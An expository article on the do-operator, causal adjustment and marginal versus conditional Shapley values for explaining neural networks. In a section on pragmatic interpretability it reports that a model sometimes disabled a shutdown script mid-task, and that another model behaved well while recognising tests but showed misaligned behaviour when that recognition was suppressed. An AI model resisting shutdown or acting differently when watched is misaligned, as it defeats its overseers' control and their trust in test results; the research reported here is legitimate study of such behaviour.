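# Interventional and observational explanations of neural networks: the do-operator on labels and features, and its practical limits

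## What the do-operator adds to observation

A neural network is a function with many learned parameters that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output, such as a score for each class. A reader can rarely tell from the parameters why a given input gets a given score. Researchers therefore produce explanations, which name the parts or properties of the input, or of the network's internal activations, that account for the output. An observational explanation describes what occurs together with an output in unaltered data, for instance that images with a high score for "bicycle" usually contain a car. An interventional explanation describes what happens to the output when someone deliberately changes something, such as by removing the car from an image.

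Observational and interventional probabilities can differ. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Ordinary probability notation can express seeing a closed umbrella but not the act of closing one, so the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator. P(Y | X = x) is the observational probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the interventional probability of Y after someone sets X to x from outside.

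### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

The operation do(X = x) is defined on a structural causal model, which describes how the data were generated. The model has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent everything the model leaves out, and in the standard case they are independent of one another. The equations can be drawn as a graph, normally without cycles, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are called its parents.

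Here is such a model for a collection of street photographs and a network that scores each one for "bicycle":

- Bicycle: present in half of the scenes, at random.
- Car: present with probability 0.9 if there is a bicycle, and 0.1 if there is none.
- Image: a product of the bicycle, the car and everything else about the scene (light, angle, camera).
- Score: f(image), where f is the trained network.

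Running the four lines in order many times gives the observational distribution. An intervention edits the lines before they are run. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, defined it as deleting the equation for X and replacing X with the constant x in the other equations. So do(car = present) replaces the second line with "Car: present" and leaves the other three unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into "car" and keeps the arrows out of it.

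*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a dice game to show how much replacing an observation with an intervention can change a probability. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum X and their difference Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the reporter instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the same as P(Y = 0), because the equation for the difference does not contain the sum.

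The sum and the difference are related because the same dice produce both. A common cause that makes two variables correlate, even if neither affects the other, is called a confounder. In the photograph model, the bicycle is a confounder of the car and the score. Confounders are often missing from the data, and data on the two variables alone do not reveal them. Schölkopf and co-authors give the example of the correlation between stork numbers and human birth rates in Europe. Storks might increase births, births might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, the causal graphs for all three explanations can produce the same observations.

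### The car and the bicycle

The photographs follow an example in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical training set where cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 and a classifier that still does not rely on cars. The proportions above give exactly that correlation. Suppose the network outputs a score of 0.95 whenever there is a bicycle and 0.05 otherwise, whether or not there is a car. A thousand photographs then divide as follows.

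| Contents of the image | Number of images | Score for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and car | 450 | 0.95 |
| Bicycle, no car | 50 | 0.95 |
| Car, no bicycle | 50 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.05 |

An analyst who wants to know whether cars affect the score might compare the average score of images with a car to that of images without one. Of the 500 images with a car, 450 have a bicycle, so the mean is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Of the 500 without a car, 50 have a bicycle, so the mean is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The gap is 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who took this gap to show what the network uses would conclude that the car is a major reason for the score.

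Setting the car gives a different result from observing it. Under do(car = present), every scene has a car, but the model's bicycle line stays the same, so half of the scenes still have a bicycle. The mean score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. The mean is the same under do(car = absent), so the effect of the car on the score is zero, as it must be for a network that ignores cars.

The 0.72 is still correct. Bicycles are 80 percentage points more common in images with a car (90% against 10%), and a bicycle raises the score by 0.90, which multiply to 0.72. The figure therefore combines a fact about the photographs with the network's response to bicycles, and does not measure the network's response to cars.

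### Adjusting for a confounder

It is sometimes possible to work out the interventional quantity without intervening. If a set of measured variables Z meets a condition that Pearl named the back-door criterion, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The adjustment formula splits the data by Z, takes the cases with X = x in each group, and averages the results across groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Ordinary conditioning averages over the same groups but weights each by P(Z = z | X = x), its share of the cases where X = x.

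The formula follows from the definition of do. In the photograph model, the joint probability of bicycle, car and score is P(bicycle) × P(car | bicycle) × P(score | bicycle, car). Setting the car removes the middle factor, because do replaces the equation that determined the car. This leaves P(bicycle) × P(score | bicycle, car). *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (Lemberger and Oblin, 2020) gives the same derivation for any variable whose direct causes are all measured.

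For the car, the groups are images with and without a bicycle. When a car is present, the mean score is 0.95 with a bicycle and 0.05 without one. Each group has weight 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.50. The means and weights are the same when the car is absent, so the adjusted difference is zero. The analyst can calculate this without editing any photographs.

A set of variables Z meets the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it contains no direct or indirect effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Conditioning on a common cause or an intermediate link in a path blocks that path. A variable that two arrows on the path point into blocks the path by default, but conditioning on it or on one of its effects can open the path, so adding more variables to Z is not always safer.

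Adjustment also needs data in every group. In the example, the answer depends on the 100 images that break the pattern, 50 with a bicycle but no car and 50 with a car but no bicycle. If every bicycle had appeared with a car, we would have no score for a bicycle alone to put into the formula.

For real photographs, the harder requirement is choosing the right variables Z to condition on. Goyal and co-authors doubt that anyone can list all the factors that link a concept such as "car" to the rest of an image. They note that conditioning on the pixels doesn't solve this, because the pixels are effects of the concept. Instead, they edit or generate images to estimate the causal concept effect, which is the difference in the model's output between the two settings of a concept.

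*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear model with a confounder Z, in which X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise. Intervening to raise X by one unit changes Y by b on average. If Z and the noise terms all have variance 1, observed cases that differ by one unit in X differ in Y by b + ac/(a² + 1) on average. The second term is the error from not adjusting for Z. It does not shrink with more data, and it can be larger than b or have the opposite sign. It is zero if Z does not directly affect Y (c = 0) or does not affect X (a = 0).

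A randomised experiment makes *a* equal to zero by design. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) states more generally that P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)) if chance alone assigns X, the assigned values are the ones of interest, and the observed outcome is the one that belongs to the assigned value. For example, a photographer who tossed a coin for each scene to decide whether to park a car in it could measure the car's effect directly by comparing the images with and without one.

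### Why a fixed function leaves room for a gap

Confounding can arise here even though a trained network is a fixed function that always gives the same image the same score. When the whole image is given, observing it and setting it lead to the same result, P(score | image = i) = P(score | do(image = i)), because anything that affects the score does so through the image. Lemberger and Oblin describe an air pump that behaves in the same way. Someone who has watched how the pressure in a room changes with the pump's speed can predict the pressure after setting the speed by hand.

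Observation and intervention can give different answers when a question concerns only a part or a property of the input. The answer to "What is the score when there is a car?" is an average over everything else in the image, so it depends on where the rest of the image comes from. When one observes a car, the rest comes from images that have cars, many of which also contain bicycles, whereas when one sets the car, the rest comes from the whole collection.

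Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this point for single input features, such as the columns of a table. With three inputs, the expected output under do(X₁ = x₁) averages over p(x₂, x₃), while the observational expectation averages over p(x₂, x₃ | x₁). The intervention removes the dependence between the first input and the other two but keeps the dependence between those two. Their smallest example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which never uses its second input, on data where both inputs are fair coin flips that always match. If we observe x₂ = 1, x₁ is also 1, so the output is 1. If we instead set x₂ = 1, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mean output is 1/2, the same as for x₂ = 0.

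Adjustment on the recorded data could not have given that 1/2, because the pair (0, 1) never occurs in them. But we can still evaluate the function at that pair. Someone explaining a network has an advantage over an epidemiologist because they have the mechanism from input to output and can run it on any input, although some of those inputs will be unlike anything in the training data.

Janzing and co-authors also distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers given to the algorithm. Overwriting the "age" column for a loan applicant changes the algorithm's input but leaves the applicant's actual age the same. The effect on the algorithm's output can therefore be described without a theory of how age, income and debt affect one another in the world. A concept such as "car" is harder to intervene on because no single input component holds it, so setting it means changing many pixels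 together.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The first two correspond to P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out differently. For example, if a photograph with a car scored 0.95, what would it have scored without the car? The rest of the scene has to stay the same, including the light and the camera angle. In the model, this means keeping the noise terms for that case and rerunning the equations with the equation for the car replaced.

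A medical example in Bareinboim and co-authors' chapter uses one model to illustrate all three rungs. A drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the others. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a certain symptom, and only resistant patients show that symptom.

1. Association: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not.
2. Intervention: if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would.
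3. Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

The drug looks good in the first comparison but bad in the second. Adjusting for the symptom recovers the 25% because it blocks the path from resistance to prescription. No experiment can measure the third number, because nobody can treat those patients again.

Information from a higher rung of the causal hierarchy answers questions on a lower one, but in general the reverse is not true. Bareinboim and co-authors prove that for almost all structural causal models, data from one rung do not determine the answers on higher rungs. Adjustment is consistent with this result because the analyst uses a graph to choose what to adjust for, and that graph is causal knowledge from outside the data.

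Interventional effects (the second rung) and counterfactual effects (the third) can differ even in a simple case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat a known example in which a player is offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, says heads and loses. The interventional effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, because the choice doesn't change expected winnings. But this player would have won $10,000 on this flip by saying tails.

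A feature can affect a network's output even when its average effect is zero. In the coin example, the prize depends on whether the call matches the coin, but averaging over the coin hides that dependence. Similarly, setting a feature could raise a network's score in half of the cases and lower it equally in the other half. In the bicycle example, the network does ignore the car, because the car makes no difference in either group.

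The ladder can also be used to check published claims about what happens inside a network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Finding an internal activation pattern that predicts refusal is first-rung evidence, while second-rung evidence comes from overwriting the pattern and finding that refusals become more or less frequent. According to the paper, researchers often gather first-rung evidence and describe it as if it were second-rung.

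### Where the idea came from

The idea of representing an action by changing an equation is older than Pearl's notation. Bareinboim and co-authors trace it to work in econometrics by Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and then by Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who spoke of "wiping out" equations in 1960. Pearl has credited a slide that the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, illustrating how manipulating a variable changes a causal diagram. Pearl's 1995 paper joined the diagrams to the equations, though it still used set(x) where later work uses do(x).

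By 2019, Janzing's and Goyal's groups were both applying the do-operator to explanations in machine learning. The 2021 survey by Schölkopf and co-authors then described the difference between observation and intervention in terms of kinds of data. At one extreme, observational data consists of independent draws from the same distribution. At the other, interventional data consists of several datasets, each resulting from a known intervention. Much real data lies in between, with distribution shifts that nobody planned or recorded.

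AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) apply the same contrast in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, a review of explanation methods for image classifiers. They argue that running all possible interventions on the data would be long, complex and impractical, and that even after an intervention it is hard to tell whether the intended change or some other, uncontrolled one caused the effect. They therefore settle for what they call observed explanations, which start from a decision that a trained network has already made and leave the data unchanged.

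## Deciding what to set and what to measure

An analyst cannot run every intervention, and which ones to run depends on the question. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer that question. In the street photographs, "How much do cars matter to the bicycle score?" could refer to either of two estimands: the gap of 0.72 between images with and without a car, or the difference of zero between do(car = present) and do(car = absent). An analyst who has not decided between them will tend to report whichever one the software computes.

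To state an interventional estimand, the analyst names the variable to set, the values to compare, the quantity to measure afterwards and the cases to average over. The cases are easy to forget, but they can change the result. If a network relied on cars for its predictions only in night scenes, the average effect of a car would be large across night photographs and zero across photographs taken at noon.

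The main pairs of a variable to set and a quantity to read off are these:

| What the analyst sets | What the analyst reads off | Question |
|---|---|---|
| An input feature, such as the income field | The network's output | Does the network respond to this number? |
| A concept, such as "contains a car" | The network's output | Does the network respond to cars, whatever they look like? |
| Labels in the training data | The output of a network trained on the changed labels | What did those labels teach the network? |
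| The label in the loss of a trained network | The gradient of the loss | In which direction would the network have to change to favour that class? |
| An internal feature | The network's output | Does the rest of the computation depend on this feature? |
| A real property of a person or object | The network's output | Would the decision change if the person changed? |
| A real property of a person or object | The real outcome | Does this property cause the outcome? |

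The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training reduces it. Its gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when something inside the network changes. Changing labels in the training data means training a new network, whereas changing the label in the loss leaves the trained network and its predictions unchanged.

### The world and the network

An explanation can concern the world that produced the data or the network as a device that turns inputs into outputs. Janzing and colleagues keep the two apart by giving each feature two symbols, for instance X̃₁ for an applicant's real income and X₁ for the number in the income field. Overwriting the field cuts the arrow from the real income to the number. If T is the set of inputs that the analyst fixes, then

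E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution.

Y in the formula is the network's output, but many texts use the same letter for the true label. The two meanings give the most different results when the label causes the features. Suppose a network estimates the chance of flu from a record of whether the patient has a fever. Of all patients, 10% have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of those with flu and 10% of those without, so 47% of patients with a fever have flu, against 2% of the others. A well-trained network correctly outputs these two figures, since fever is good evidence of flu. Changing the fever entry from "no" to "yes" therefore raises its output by 45 percentage points. But raising people's temperature in a sauna does not give them flu, so the true rate under do(fever = yes) stays at 10%. The effect of fever is 45 points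 if Y is the output and zero if Y is the true label.

An experimenter can also set something in the world and measure the network's output. If an applicant loses a job, income falls and debt may rise, and all of these changes reach the lender's model. Overwriting the employment field changes only that field. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) therefore passes the intervention through a causal model of the world before running the network, which gives the total effect on the output. The more common partial dependence plot varies one input, leaves the others at their recorded values and averages the outputs, so it shows only the direct effect. The total effect is closer to what an applicant would want to know, but computing it requires a causal model that few lenders have.

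Which system to study depends on the purpose. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues distinguish model audit from scientific inference in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). An auditor doubts the model, so they check it against known facts or legal norms, and may care how it behaves even on unrealistic combinations of inputs. A scientist who trusts the model, ideally after several audits, uses it to learn about the world.

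The paper's example of scientific inference is a neural network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from all the attributes in a Portuguese school dataset. The researcher wants the expected mathematics grade for each grade in Portuguese, E[Y | X_p = x_p], which is an observational estimand about the world. The researcher can estimate it by averaging the network's outputs over pupils who have that Portuguese grade. The curve rises mainly between grades 8 and 17 on a scale of 0 to 20, and is very uncertain outside that range. As the paper stresses, the curve shows only an association, so a school cannot use it to determine whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve results in mathematics.

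The two purposes also lead to different scores for input features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) ranked the inputs of a loan-default model by interventional and observational Shapley values (scores that divide a prediction among the inputs), then replaced the top-ranked inputs with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is good evidence for anyone who wants to know which inputs affect the model's output, but the test changes the inputs, so it was likely to favour the interventional scores. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends interventional scores in a court and observational ones in a hospital, presumably because a court needs to know what the model used, while a doctor wants to learn about the patient from the data.

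### Reading causes in the world from a model's response

Sometimes the network's response to a changed input does correspond to a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when. They switch a feature between 0 and 1 in every case, keep the other inputs as they are, and average the change in the model's prediction. According to their main theorem, this average is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the true outcome, provided that:

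- the model reproduces P(Y | X) exactly;
- the data show the independences that the causal graph implies, and no others;
- the inputs include no effects of the outcome;
- there are no unobserved variables.

The flu network breaks the third condition. Even when all four conditions hold, a non-zero average is stronger evidence than a zero average. A direct cause can average zero if its opposite effects in different cases cancel out, which the theorem does not account for. Indirect causes also average zero because the analyst holds the direct causes fixed.

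The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In the paper's example, a model predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. If the model also receives the temperature, and hot weather explains the whole correlation, changing the sales figure does not change the prediction. If nobody recorded the temperature, sales carry information about it, so raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings. Cheng and colleagues call such a feature a proxy, meaning a measured effect of an unmeasured direct cause, and accept it as a substitute for that cause. This is reasonable for judging whether a model has picked up on something real, but it would mislead someone deciding how to prevent drownings, because banning ice cream would not reduce them.

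Unmeasured causes can also make a model respond to features unrelated to the outcome. Suppose ice-cream sales depend on hot weather and advertising, and a model predicts drownings from sales and advertising but not temperature. High sales without advertising suggest a hot day, so the model will respond to advertising as well as sales. An independence test exposes this error, because advertising on its own is unrelated to drownings. The test does not help when unmeasured variables link a feature to the outcome through another measured cause. If an unmeasured direct cause has no measured cause or effect of its own, the authors consider the causal reading impossible.

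They checked the theorems on data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. Features with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes at a rate of about 93–99% when all variables were measured, and 84–99% when two to six variables were hidden but had measured causes or effects. With six hidden causes that had neither, the rate was 69–74%. These figures appear to be the share of true causes recovered, which would not count false alarms.

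Accurate predictions do not establish the first condition. On simulated insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a claim with 98.6% accuracy. The six largest effects in the regression all belonged to true direct causes, but accident severity, which is not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth in the random forest.

A similar result holds for partial dependence plots, because averaging over the other inputs has the same form as the adjustment formula. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) credits Zhao and Hastie with the result that the plot estimates an input's effect on the true outcome if the other inputs meet the back-door criterion. *Prediction of Workplace Injuries* (2019) applies this to age, averaging over job tenure. But older workers have had more time to build up tenure. If tenure is partly an effect of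 age, it fails the criterion, and the plot leaves out any effect age has through tenure.

### Hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart

Analysts rarely know in advance what the variables inside a network are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends that researchers state not only the estimand but also the class of interventions that would measure it and the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish. The paper gives the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, researchers cannot tell from those texts which of the two an internal feature tracks.

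An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses in an equivalence class give it the same value. If every bicycle in the street photographs had appeared with a car, the hypotheses "the network uses bicycles" and "the network uses cars" would fit the recorded scores equally well, and the effect of cars would not be identifiable from those scores.

Joshi and colleagues describe several common claims that go further than their evidence:

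| Evidence | Claim | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier can predict sentiment from a layer's activations | The network represents sentiment at that layer | Later layers ignore the information |
| Overwriting some components' activations (activation patching) changes the output | Those components are the mechanism | Other components could produce the same behaviour |
| Adding a direction to the activations makes refusals more frequent | The network has a refusal variable | The direction mixes refusal with other concepts |
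| A feature is active on honest texts | The feature represents honesty | The honest texts were also more formal |

A pilot study of 50 papers compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording implied a higher rung of Pearl's ladder than the method could support. The figure fell to 47% when conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were excused. This estimate is rough because language models did the rating, and when seven of them rated the same claims with the same instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The criteria are also inconsistent, since "encodes" is classified as a counterfactual claim in the rating instructions but "X encodes Y" is classified as a claim of association in the paper's closing checklist.

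The paper also considers counterfactuals largely unverifiable, because overwriting an activation does not supply a structural causal model. For individual activations, one can object that the network's own code is such a model, since rerunning the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation replaced gives the output that this run would have had. The objection does not extend to concepts such as honesty, because the code does not define them in terms of activations.

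### Whether a method need only work

Some researchers put less weight on establishing what a feature is. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, and learned little from better reconstruction scores. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly argues that explanations should also be judged by what they enable people to do.

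Working this way can still produce causal evidence. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task. After reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected that its instructions conflicted, so they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time. The team set an input and measured the behaviour, without examining any activations.

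Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team accept much of this and warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The disagreement matters most when a result has to hold outside the test. The DeepMind team's leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. How well this figure estimates the model's behaviour in situations it takes to be real depends on what else the subtraction changed. If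 it also made the model less likely to refuse, part of the 8% came from that change rather than from reduced recognition of the test.

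## Setting input features

A trained network needs a value for every input, so dropping a feature means replacing its value with another. When a lender measures how much an applicant's income contributed to a score, the result depends on which value replaces the income.

The simplest replacement is a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the network's gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that changing the reference from zero to the average can reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same prediction.

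Many methods avoid depending on one reference by averaging the outputs over many replacement values. The analyst still has to decide where these values come from. Most of the debate about this choice concerns Shapley values.

### The Shapley formula and its two fillings

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a network, the features are the team and the prediction is what they earn. Let v(T) be the network's average output when the features in a set T keep their actual values and the analyst fills in the others. Adding feature j to the set changes this average by v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T). The size of the change depends on which features are already in T, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which one could add the n features:

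φ_j = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T that do not contain j. The weight is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in T come before j. The values of all features add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, software usually samples them.

The formula leaves open how to fill in the features outside T. There are two common answers:

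- The conditional expectation, v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T], takes the missing values from cases that share the values in T.
- The marginal expectation, v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)], takes them from all cases.

Suppose T contains only an income of $20,000. The conditional filling uses the debts and ages of applicants who also earn $20,000, while the marginal filling uses those of all applicants. Conditional filling gives an observational quantity. Janzing and colleagues use the do-operator to derive that marginal filling gives E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)], where Y is the network's output. The two fillings give the same result if the features are independent.

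Their example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary inputs that are always equal, shows what happens when the features are dependent. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Inputs that keep their values | Conditional filling | Marginal filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the conditional filling, adding x₂ first raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Adding it second changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the mean of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, and x₁ gets the other 0.25. With the marginal filling, adding x₂ never changes the average output, so x₂ gets zero and x₁ gets the full 0.5. Only the marginal version reflects that the function ignores x₂.

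In a linear model, the effect grows with the correlation. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ for two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The marginal value of the first feature is β₁x₁, and its conditional value is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but the conditional value is still ρβ₂x₁/2.

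In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. If developers leave a sensitive attribute out of a model, a conditional value can show that the predictions still correlate with it, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find this.

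SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, added to the confusion between the two versions. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the values with the conditional expectation in 2017. Because that is hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent and approximated it with the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is itself the right quantity, and that researchers who replace it with better estimates of the conditional expectation make the explanations worse.

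### Combinations that never occur

The main objection to marginal filling is that it runs the network on inputs that could not exist. In Rozenfeld's example, a dataset records age and whether someone has a driving licence, and mixing values from different people can produce a licence holder under 16. The training data don't directly show what the network should output for such a person, so the explanation depends partly on an arbitrary output.

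Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They extended SHAP's sampling method to dependent features and found that it came closer to the true Shapley values, which they take to be the conditional ones. For a linear model, the marginal values follow directly from the coefficients, so those values are wrong only if the conditional values are the right target.

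The objection is stronger for flexible models. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) study permutation importance in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. This method shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. Like marginal filling, it breaks the link between that feature and the others. For a linear model fitted by least squares, they prove that the expected importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, so the impossible combinations cause no particular problem. A neural network, unlike a linear model, may extrapolate unpredictably beyond the data.

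Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to those five features. The marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional values failed far less often.

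The errors arose because mixing two ordinary points also breaks the agreement among the features. The marginal filling therefore created new outliers, and the detector responded to them. This case is unusually hard for the marginal version because the model's only task was to detect unusual combinations of features.

A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is more worrying for auditors. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional value was similar for both networks. Other columns contain information about sex, so a network can stop using the sex field without changing its predictions much.

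Both values describe the second network accurately. Overwriting the sex field no longer affects its output, but nearly everyone still gets the same prediction as before. An auditor who looked only at the marginal value could miss a bias that the network kept, and a developer could exploit this. More generally, two networks that agree on all realistic inputs can have different marginal values, because they may respond differently to unrealistic ones.

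Several methods try to keep the inputs realistic without giving up on changing them. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation:

- Conditional model reliance varies a feature only in ways that fit the values of the other features.
- Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. The version in the paper first transforms the data to a normal distribution.
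- Restricted designs for accumulated local effects change a feature in small steps near its recorded values and add up the resulting changes in the output.

All of these methods restrict the intervention to changes that the data can support. An analyst who uses them learns less about how the network would respond to a rare combination of features, which could matter when testing its safety.

### How the dispute stands in 2026

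In 2020, Chen and colleagues argued that marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", so the choice between them depends on the application. Their loan experiment favoured marginal values, and their gene experiment favoured conditional values.

The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a drug response simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a group of correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value, because the conditional values gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Conditional values are therefore useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but they are not causal, since a gene with no effect also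 gets credit if it correlates with one that has an effect.

Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, also helped the marginal values recover more of the true genes. This worked about as well as using conditional values with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

Rozenfeld rejects this compromise and considers conditional Shapley values unsound. With two correlated features, a conditional value is the average of the value if the first feature causes the second and the value if the second causes the first. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, but considers the marginal version's difficulties practical, caused by sparse data and by models that extrapolate poorly.

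This argument counts against reading conditional values as effects, but they can also be read as a measure of information, as Gnasso (2026) does in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Gnasso writes that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions is not settled and that they have different estimands. The marginal version concerns the effect of intervening on the network's inputs, and the conditional version concerns which features carry information about the prediction in the observed data. This distinction fits the experiments well, since each version did better on tests of its own estimand.

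The practical gap between the versions is narrowing. Conditional values used to lack reliable error bars, but Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a conditional measure of a feature's overall importance. In simulations with 500 cases and normally distributed features, which suit the method, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91–96% of the time. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, use the marginal filling by default, so analysts who accept the default report an interventional quantity, whether or not they intend to.

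It is less clear that the choice helps the people who use the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones, in a study with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Participants reviewed cases with or without an explanation, which was displayed the same way for every definition. Across 3,735 reviews, no definition made decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations did make participants more confident. Standard measures of an explanation's quality were also poor predictors of how clear people found it. An explanation can therefore be correct for its estimand and still lead people to trust a prediction too much.

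### Using a causal graph of the features

Neither filling accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. The season affects the temperature, but not the other way round. Suppose the model ignores the season and adds 100 rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 11 °C. On a day at 13 °C it predicts 200 rentals more than average. The marginal version attributes all 200 to the temperature in both winter and autumn, even though 13 °C is warm for winter and may be cool for autumn.

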